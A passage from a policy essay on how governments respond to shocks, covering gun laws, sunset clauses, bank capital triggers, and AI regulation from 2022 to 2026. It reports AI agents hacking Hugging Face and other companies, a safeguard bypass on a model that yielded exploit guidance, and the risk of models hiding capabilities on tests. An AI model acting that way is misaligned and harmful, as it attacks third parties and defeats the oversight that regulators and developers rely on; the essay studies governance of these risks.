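Luca and colleagues found that the effect of mass shootings on enacted gun laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republican control, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Under Democratic control, mass shootings had no significant effect on enacted laws. They also found no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions.

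Many Republican legislators believe that armed citizens can stop a gunman, so they see a shooting as a reason to let more people carry guns. AI shocks can divide people in the same way. After the Hugging Face attack, some people wanted a halt to AI development, while the company's chief executive wanted defenders everywhere to have more AI.

The finding rests on a count of laws, which gives a minor change to hunting permits the same weight as a ban. There are also exceptions from after the study period. In Florida, for example, a Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 within weeks of the 2018 Parkland school shooting. Such exceptions seem unusual. Research described in ProMarket, covering votes on more than 15,000 state gun bills from 2011 to 2022, suggests that legislators rarely break with their party after a shooting. Two Texas Republicans did so after the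 2022 Uvalde school shooting, but the bill they supported failed.

Poliquin expects gun-control groups to do better in future because they are better organised and now have specific policies ready each time the issue returns to the news. This kind of preparation matters in Kingdon's account of policy windows, although the groups' opponents can prepare too.

Shocks can produce many outcomes besides tighter or looser rules. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in industrialised democracies. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures that hid inaction to stronger incentives, more disclosure, reorganised agencies and stricter standards. Because the book covers only major crises, it can't show how often smaller shocks lead to no change.

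Its categories help explain the four cases above. American states chose disclosure, and the EU relied heavily on standards for the ships themselves. In the drilling case the most visible response was a reorganisation, which looks decisive when a minister announces it, but another reorganisation undid much of it sixteen years later.

### Whether crisis laws should expire

Romano doubts that lasting oversight is usually a good thing, at least in finance. Legislators in a crisis have to be seen doing something before anyone knows what went wrong, so they pass existing proposals, many of which address other problems. Those laws then stay in place. Romano points out that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from a widely criticised auditing requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it had passed after the Enron scandal.

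Firms may stop objecting once they have paid to comply. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, as saying that burdensome regulation could act as "a bit of a moat" around his business. Higgs makes the same point about firms that come to defend rules they once opposed.

Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. In the version described in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), a crisis law would last five or six years, and a panel of independent experts would then judge it against criteria Congress wrote into it at the start. In *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021), Romano and the ecologist Simon Levin compare the process to evolution, with legislators revising old rules as conditions change.

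McDonnell replies that five or six years after a crash, the economy is often booming, the public has lost interest and the industry is at its most persuasive, so a good law could expire for lack of votes to renew it. He would keep the independent panel but drop the automatic expiry. Romano answers that an open review is still better than letting an industry quietly weaken a rule through a friendly agency. That is a good argument for the review, but it supports automatic expiry less well.

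In a legislature where most bills fail, a law's survival depends heavily on whether it continues or expires by default. As an invented example, suppose Congress has a 10% chance of repealing a permanent law in any five-year period, and an 80% chance of renewing the same law if it is set to expire every five years. After 20 years, the permanent version has a 66% chance of survival (0.9^4) and the expiring version has a 41% chance (0.8^4).

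Actual expiry clauses have a varied record:

- Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" in 1994 for ten years, and let the ban lapse in 2004.
- Blackman (2011), in *Regulating After Crises*, credits expiry clauses with forcing a later debate over the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001. After several renewals, three of its surveillance powers lapsed in 2020.
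- A programme to protect dangerous chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because one senator objected to a quick vote. The House had just voted 409 to 1 to extend it.

The chemical plants are the worrying case, because almost nobody in the House wanted the programme to end.

Evidence on sunset reviews in US states is inconclusive. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that reviews in Texas have saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on them. That figure counts only savings, some of which could have come from cutting something useful. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research as mixed and notes that several states repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with milder audits.

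Romano is right that some crisis laws are bad, and McDonnell agrees with her about several. He also lists some that few people would now give up, including those that created the Federal Reserve after the panic of 1907 and federal deposit insurance in the Depression. Romano accepts in her later paper that growth in regulation isn't necessarily a mistake. They now disagree mostly about which error is more likely, keeping a bad law or losing a good one. When the underlying danger is growing, as it is with AI, losing a good law does more harm, but detailed rules also go out of date faster. McDonnell's compulsory review without automatic expiry deals with both problems reasonably well.

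### Why some gains were harder to undo

The cases differ most clearly in how many people had to agree before a rule could be weakened or repealed. To weaken the EU's tanker rules, opponents would have needed a majority in the European Parliament and the support of most national governments, and the worldwide limits would still have applied. Each of the 50 state legislatures controls its own breach-notification law, although a single federal statute could override them all. Undoing part of Dodd-Frank required 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and the banks' allies got 67. The Interior Department could revise its drilling rule on its own after inviting public comments.

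Whether oversight lasts also depends on who would profit from repeal. Once shipowners had scrapped their single-hulled tankers and paid for double-hulled ones, they had no reason to want the old ships back as competitors. Mid-sized banks, by contrast, had lower costs every year under looser supervision. A driller can likewise save money on its next well if a rule is repealed, even if it followed the rule on every previous one.

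A third difference is whether the safeguard needs renewing. A double hull keeps protecting a ship even if the agency's budget is cut, but inspectors must be paid every year and replaced when they leave. This helps explain why staffing and funding so often fell behind what the law required, and it suggests some caution about AI oversight that consists mainly of a new office.

These explanations are tentative because they rest on only four well-known cases. The two sets of rules that lasted best also differ from the others in ways that have little to do with design. Shipping rules never divided European parties as drilling divided American ones, and notification laws didn't threaten anyone's main business. A change of government might have weakened the bank and drilling rules however carefully Congress or the department had written them.

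Enforcement is probably the easiest part of oversight to lose, because nobody has to repeal a law to end it. When the consumer bureau dropped its cases in 2025, the laws the companies had allegedly broken were still in force.

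## What governments have done after AI shocks, 2022 to 2026

AI oversight is much younger than the rules on tankers, banks and drilling, so nobody can yet say how much of it will last ten years. But governments have been responding to AI shocks since early 2023, and some of the measures they adopted are already gone.

### After ChatGPT

China wrote binding rules fastest. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The measures took effect that August. A company whose chatbot could influence Chinese public opinion must register its algorithm and complete a security assessment. The measures also require output to uphold "core socialist values", so they protect the state's control of information at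 least as much as they protect people from dangerous AI. Officials could move quickly partly because they had just finished writing rules on deepfakes.

The United States began with voluntary commitments from companies. President Joe Biden met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. Seven companies made commitments in July and eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, they agreed to red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its weaknesses. The companies intended the July commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the text of those commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy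 AI* (2023). Congress has passed no such rules, so under their own terms the commitments still stand, but nobody is responsible for enforcing them.

Biden added some compulsion on 30 October 2023. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report any training run of more than 10^26 computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. (DeepSeek released R1 the same day.)

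Some technical guidance from the Biden years lasted longer. The Commerce Department had set up a US AI Safety Institute, which published guidelines on preventing AI misuse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added advice on generative AI to a widely adopted risk framework, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The Trump administration kept the safety institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The guidance was all voluntary, which may help explain why it attracted less hostility than the order.

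Two days after Biden signed his order, Britain opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration committed them to little beyond further cooperation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, neither Britain nor the United States signed the closing statement.

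Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, grew out of a taskforce that the government began funding in April 2023. It survived a change of government in 2024 and was still publishing test results in December 2026, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left AI to existing regulators. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

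The European Union passed the most demanding law, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict duties for risky ones such as screening job applicants, and had no chapter on general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added rules for such models. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with a voluntary code in November 2023, but negotiators agreed on binding rules the following month. The United States Congress similarly added a safety requirement to a bill it was already considering in 1938, after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

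Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks found, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for violations.

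### State laws without an obvious shock

DeepSeek's release of R1 led to hardly any new safety law. Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's app within days, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices, but all three were mainly worried about where users' data went. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, and his administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, dealt mostly with winning a race against China. The shock gave legislators who already disliked restrictions another argument against them, as mass shootings have done in states under Republican control.

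California then adopted the first American safety law for the most capable models, though no obvious shock prompted it. An earlier bill that failed had made the law easier to pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which drew on their report and came from state senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047.

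SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would probably not have qualified under that heading. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

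New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The New York law gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the New York law, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude. New York's legislators had voted three months before Anthropic detected the campaign, so it couldn't have prompted their vote. A House committee held a hearing, but four weeks after the disclosure Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and California's took effect on schedule three weeks later.

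### The European delay

The EU meanwhile loosened its AI Act by delaying most of the duties for high-risk uses. These were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and businesses had complained about the burden. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It moved most of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

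The amendment came into force six days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but the timing was a coincidence, since the EU had been working on the amendment for months. The delay also left in place the rules for general-purpose models, which are the ones that would apply to OpenAI's agents.

The same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of real people, effective December 2026. This combination fits John Coffee's argument that technical rules are easier to weaken than rules the public understands.

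### The White House after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By late May the White House seemed ready for Trump to sign an executive order on advanced AI and had invited leading AI executives, but it then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

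The delay made the order less strict for companies. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It never mentions Claude Mythos Preview, but it came eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement and is almost entirely about cyberattacks, so the model is a likely cause. The order sets up a testing process with several steps:

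1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether its unreleased model crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides.
3. If it does, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before other partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose which partners receive early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure first.

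A company can decline at every step. The order also says that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Trump placed firmer demands on the government itself. The order gave agencies 30 days to prioritise defending their own networks, and required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. It also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. It provided no new money; officials only had to check whether existing grant programmes had funds they could redirect.

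The same month, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully against a single company. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's general-use model Fable 5 that got it to find software weaknesses and show how to exploit them. When the government heard of this, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

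The administration had just ruled out licensing, yet it in effect took two leading models offline under a law written for other purposes. This complicates the idea that Washington was doing nothing, but the restriction ended within weeks and created no procedure for future cases.

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework on schedule at the start of August. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked three companies. The White House did not immediately explain how it would measure the models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). It also would not reveal who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). As of 10 September, it had still not published the document (CBS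 News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

There is good reason to keep hacking tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide its skill, and an attacker could learn from them. Keeping the rest of a voluntary framework secret is harder to justify, since outsiders then can't tell whether anyone is following it. The White House plan would also exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Such models are less capable than the best closed ones, but once someone has downloaded one, no company can monitor what they do with it.

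### The kill switch bill

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the House of Representatives. The bill is popularly named for its "kill switch", a requirement that developers of the most powerful models be able to shut them down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model or limit what it does.

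Roll Call reports that under the bill, a company without a working shutdown switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day. One day of ignoring an order could cost up to twenty times California's maximum fine for a violation. The bill leaves CISA to decide which companies, models and incidents the rules would cover, so its sponsors could introduce it quickly without settling the hardest questions.

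In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a shutdown switch that companies would control instead of the government. This removes the objection that officials might misuse the power to shut down a business, but the switch would be of little use if a company didn't want to stop.

Legislators had prepared other remedies before the attack. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated a draft bill, then called the Great American AI Act, by early June, the week Trump signed his order. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework at the same time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that proposal provision by provision. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. In Kingdon's terms, the solution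 stream already held several proposals when the summer's incidents occurred.

### Nineteen days in the Senate

The most promising negotiations were in the Senate, where Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill about catastrophic risk. On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Gold reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). By the next morning they were disagreeing about how far it should go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026).

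The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked companies to prove that they were meeting it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The federal government could also have blocked unsafe models, and federal law would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks.

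Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, was one of the main obstacles. Companies dislike following different rules in different states, and Cruz wanted a federal standard to deal with what he called a "patchwork" of state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Preemption was also a problem for the Obernolte–Trahan bill, now called the Frontier Act. The bill would make large developers publish safety frameworks, much as California already does, but some safety advocates disliked it because it would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

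A federal law can reduce oversight. Replacing California's law with a stronger one would benefit the country, but replacing it with a federal standard that nobody enforced would leave companies with fewer duties than before, even though a count of statutes would show an increase.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that none of the safety bills seemed to have enough support to advance. Thune doubted that his own bill would get "any traction". Newspapers were treating the situation as a crisis, but several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

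Republican leaders outside the talks saw no need for a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that companies could police themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The June export controls lend some support to his claim about existing powers. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Unlike the Republican leaders, technology executives were calling for regulation, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes.

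On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that their talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that unless the parties agreed, his committee could take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Roll Call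 reported these details in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Cruz's objection was partly about design, and he said he shared concerns about AI safety. A board that can set binding standards for the country's most valuable companies does need some check on its power. But the Senate adjourned without passing his bill or Warner's. Brian Schatz, one of Warner's co-sponsors, told reporters that the Senate should come back before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and otherwise deal with AI afterwards. Leicht and Elmore warn against this kind of plan, which relies on another shock to win votes that were missing after the last one.

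### The voluntary accord

On the day the Senate declined to consider Warner's bill, Trump met technology executives at the White House and released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that he and the leaders of six companies had signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also agreed to have independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intend, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

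The last promise clearly responds to the summer's incidents, and it makes the accord more specific than the commitments of July 2023, which companies made before any AI agent had carried out a break-in. But fewer companies signed the accord, and the legal position is much the same as it was three years earlier. The accord also sets a weaker expectation of regulation. The 2023 text referred to future regulations that would replace it, while the 2026 text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

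Trump told reporters that the accord was "almost like a constitution" and a form of protection. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Nuclear operators also adopted voluntary rules after Three Mile Island, but a federal regulator and an institute with inspectors backed those rules. Schatz noted that several AI companies were approaching some of the largest stock market listings in history, which gives them a strong reason to avoid costly delays. The companies also have political influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times'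 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

At the same event Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he didn't name any members or explain its powers. On 4 October he announced a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Congress hasn't written the task force into law, so it can disappear as easily as Biden's order did.

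### Subpoenas, China and the election

In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible breaches of consumer law. It sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

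The FTC's investigation has more legal force than the accord because a subpoena is compulsory. The investigation needed no new law, since the agency can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. That power lets the FTC punish a company that misleads customers about how safe its model is, but an AI agent that attacks a stranger's computer doesn't obviously deceive a customer.

International cooperation made less progress. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, and that November Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the autumn of 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though a summit with Xi had brought some progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Competition with China also affects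 domestic law, because Johnson and Cruz both cite it as a reason for caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would accept a verifiable pause only if it were global and included China.

China has continued to add domestic rules. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and a Cybersecurity Law amendment that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to monitor AI risks better. Chinese regulators can impose such rules without waiting for a shock or persuading an opposition party, but outsiders have more trouble finding out how strictly the rules are enforced.

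Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that in December the kill switch bill and others were still in committee. Moran had joined two Democrats to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is meant to help Congress move faster. Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a permanent committee of both chambers, modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Solender reported that Lieu had privately suggested to Democratic leaders in September that they create a committee on AI if they won the House.

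Every bill that Congress hasn't passed will expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January. Sponsors can reuse the text and much of the argument when they reintroduce their bills, as Wiener did in California. But Democrats still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Thomas Massie, a Republican representative who is leaving Congress, doubts that it will ever "bite the hand that feeds it", because technology companies help to write the laws and fund the politicians.

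### The record so far

The table leaves out the narrow restrictions on DeepSeek's app and most of the bills that went nowhere.

| Shock | Main response | Time from shock to response | Binding on AI companies? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | White House commitments | 8 months | No | On paper |
| ChatGPT | China's generative AI rules | 8 months | Yes | Yes |
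| ChatGPT | US Executive Order 14110 | 11 months | Partly | No, revoked in January 2025 |
| ChatGPT | UK AI Safety Institute | 11 months | No | Yes, under a new name |
| ChatGPT | EU rules for general-purpose models | 20 months to become law, 32 to apply | Yes | Yes |
| No obvious shock | California's SB 53 | – | Yes | Yes |
| No obvious shock | New York's RAISE Act | – | Yes | From January 2027 |
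| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 and its testing framework | 8 weeks for the order, 4 months for the framework | No | Yes, but unpublished as of September |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | House kill switch bill | 1 week | It would be | Not passed |
| Incidents of summer 2026 | FTC investigation | Within about 3 months | Yes | Under way in October |
| Warnings and incidents, September 2026 | Senate bill on catastrophic risk | Talks had already begun | It would be | Not passed |
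| Warnings and incidents, September 2026 | Voluntary accord | 3 weeks | No | On paper |
| Warnings and incidents, September 2026 | Federal AI task force | Under 4 weeks | No | Announced in October |

Responses have become much faster. The White House took eight months to obtain promises from companies after ChatGPT, and three weeks after Coxon's resignation. This is evidence against the view that vigilance erodes, at least among politicians. The speed is partly misleading, however, because a bill or an accord takes days to produce, while a statute usually takes years. The newer American responses also place weaker legal demands on companies. Biden's order required companies to report on their largest models, while Trump's explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing. The change of president explains this better than numbness to repeated shocks does, because Trump revoked the reporting duty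 before any of the later shocks had happened.

Federal action looks most like a surge followed by a retreat. The 2023 order lasted less than 15 months, the export controls lasted weeks, and the Senate talks went from momentum to stalemate in 19 days. Coffee would expect a technical rule like the reporting duty to be vulnerable, but that can't fully explain the retreat, because California and the EU have kept rules that rely on similar thresholds.

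The EU, China and the American states fit the ratchet better. They have repealed none of their main AI safety laws, though the EU has so far delayed one part of its Act. Their experience also gives some support to the advice not to wait for shocks. The EU could respond to ChatGPT with binding rules because it already had a bill under way, and California passed its law in a calm period. But Congress had many prepared bills in 2026, and they made little difference because the president and the House leadership opposed them.

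Laws passed by legislatures have generally lasted, while actions by presidents have not. This agrees with the older cases, in which rules lasted longer when more people had to agree to weaken them. The finding is tentative for AI because Brussels and Sacramento have more legislators who favour regulation than Washington does, so politics could account for much of the difference.

It is too early to tell whether the new laws will last. The EU's AI Act has been in force for 28 months and California's SB 53 for 11, whereas Congress loosened Dodd-Frank almost eight years after passing it. It is also too early to conclude that the shocks of 2026 failed to produce legislation. The AI Act became law 20 months after ChatGPT's release, even though a bill was already under consideration, and the same interval after the Hugging Face attack ends in March 2028.

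## Powers and triggers settled before the next shock

Congress had many AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had the votes to pass. Some people want governments and companies to decide now what they will do after the next shock, because a rule already in force needs no new vote. The usual tool is a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that obliges or empowers someone to act once it is met. American bank regulators have worked with triggers since 1992, and AI companies began writing voluntary ones in 2023. Their experience suggests that a trigger can replace some of the attention a crisis brings, but somebody still has to watch the measurements and be willing to act on them.

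### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has five parts:

- something to measure, such as a bank's capital or an AI model's score on hacking tests
- a threshold
- a person or body that decides whether a case has crossed the threshold
- a required or permitted response
- a cost for ignoring it

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that building it safely was impossible. This promise sounds firm, but it specifies a response without a measurement or threshold, and Anthropic itself decides when it applies.

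Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend tying triggers to observable events. Two of their examples are an AI system completing weeks-long software projects without help and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders could test for the first, but the best evidence on the second is inside companies that may not want to share it. The proposed response is mild, since officials would only have to rethink plans that assume advanced AI is far off.

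The penalty for ignoring a trigger has to be large compared with the cost of obeying it. Suppose that pausing a training run costs a company $200 million, and that a company that doesn't pause has a 50% chance of getting caught. On its own, a fine then deters the company only if it exceeds $400 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation falls far short of that, while the House kill switch bill's $20 million a day would reach $400 million in 20 days. Companies also care about lawsuits and their reputations, so a smaller fine could be enough.

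### Closing a failing bank on schedule

In the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, hoping they would recover. They also lowered the minimum net worth for these lenders from 5% of deposits to 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982, as more of them were failing to meet it. The owners of an insolvent lender have little left to lose, so many made risky loans. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

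Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which took much of the decision away from regulators. A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. As capital falls, regulators have to impose tougher measures:

| Category | Capital as a share of total assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
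| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 3% to 4% | It must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must also take stronger steps, such as making it sell shares or replace its directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Regulators must normally close it within 90 days |

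Banks must also meet ratios that weight assets by risk, and a bank's worst result determines its category. Regulators can postpone a closure, but they must document their reasons. If a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, an inspector general must investigate why supervisors didn't prevent it. Ignoring the trigger therefore has consequences for regulators as well as for the bank.

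There is some evidence that banks respond before they reach a threshold. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks raised their capital ratios after the law took effect, without taking on more credit risk to compensate.

The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test of prompt corrective action. The GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White later estimated that delays in closing banks could account for more than a third of the fund's losses from bank failures between 2007 and 2014.

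The trouble was largely in how banks' capital was measured. A bank with $100 million in assets and $98 million in debts is at the 2% threshold. If its assets are really worth 5% less than its accounts show, it is already $3 million short of what it owes. Regulators who close it within the 90-day deadline are still acting after it has become insolvent.

Silicon Valley Bank never reached the first threshold before it failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. It was still officially well capitalised because its capital ratios excluded about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured. Those losses were nearly as large as its total equity of about $16 billion.

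Prompt corrective action made it harder for regulators to wait indefinitely, as they had in the 1980s, but it couldn't make them act on problems that the capital figures didn't yet show. The GAO recommended adding other warning signs to the trigger. That seems right for AI too, because nobody has a measure of its danger that is even as good as bank capital.

### Building a reserve while times are good

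Prompt corrective action begins when a bank is already weakening, but the countercyclical capital buffer, part of the Basel III international banking standards, starts earlier. When lending is growing unusually fast, a national authority can make banks hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. The authority releases the requirement in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

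The standard guide compares a country's ratio of credit to gross domestic product with its long-run trend. The difference, in percentage points, is the gap. For gaps between 2 and 10 points, the suggested buffer is:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The guide's suggested buffer is zero when the gap is below two points, 1.25% when it is six points, and the full 2.5% when it is above ten. Banks normally get a year to meet an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

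Britain had raised its buffer to 1% by the end of 2018 and was planning to double it when Covid-19 arrived. On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut it to zero. American regulators had the same power but had not used it, so they had no buffer to release in 2020. They still had not used it by the end of 2025. The formula is only a guide, so officials have to choose to impose a cost on banks during a boom, when the danger seems remote and banks are at their most popular. Britain and several other countries now aim for a positive buffer even in ordinary conditions, so that officials do not have to recognise a boom in time.

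An AI version could require companies to expand their security and monitoring as their models improve, whether or not there has been a recent incident. The American record suggests making this the default, because an optional power may never be used.

### Promises to stop

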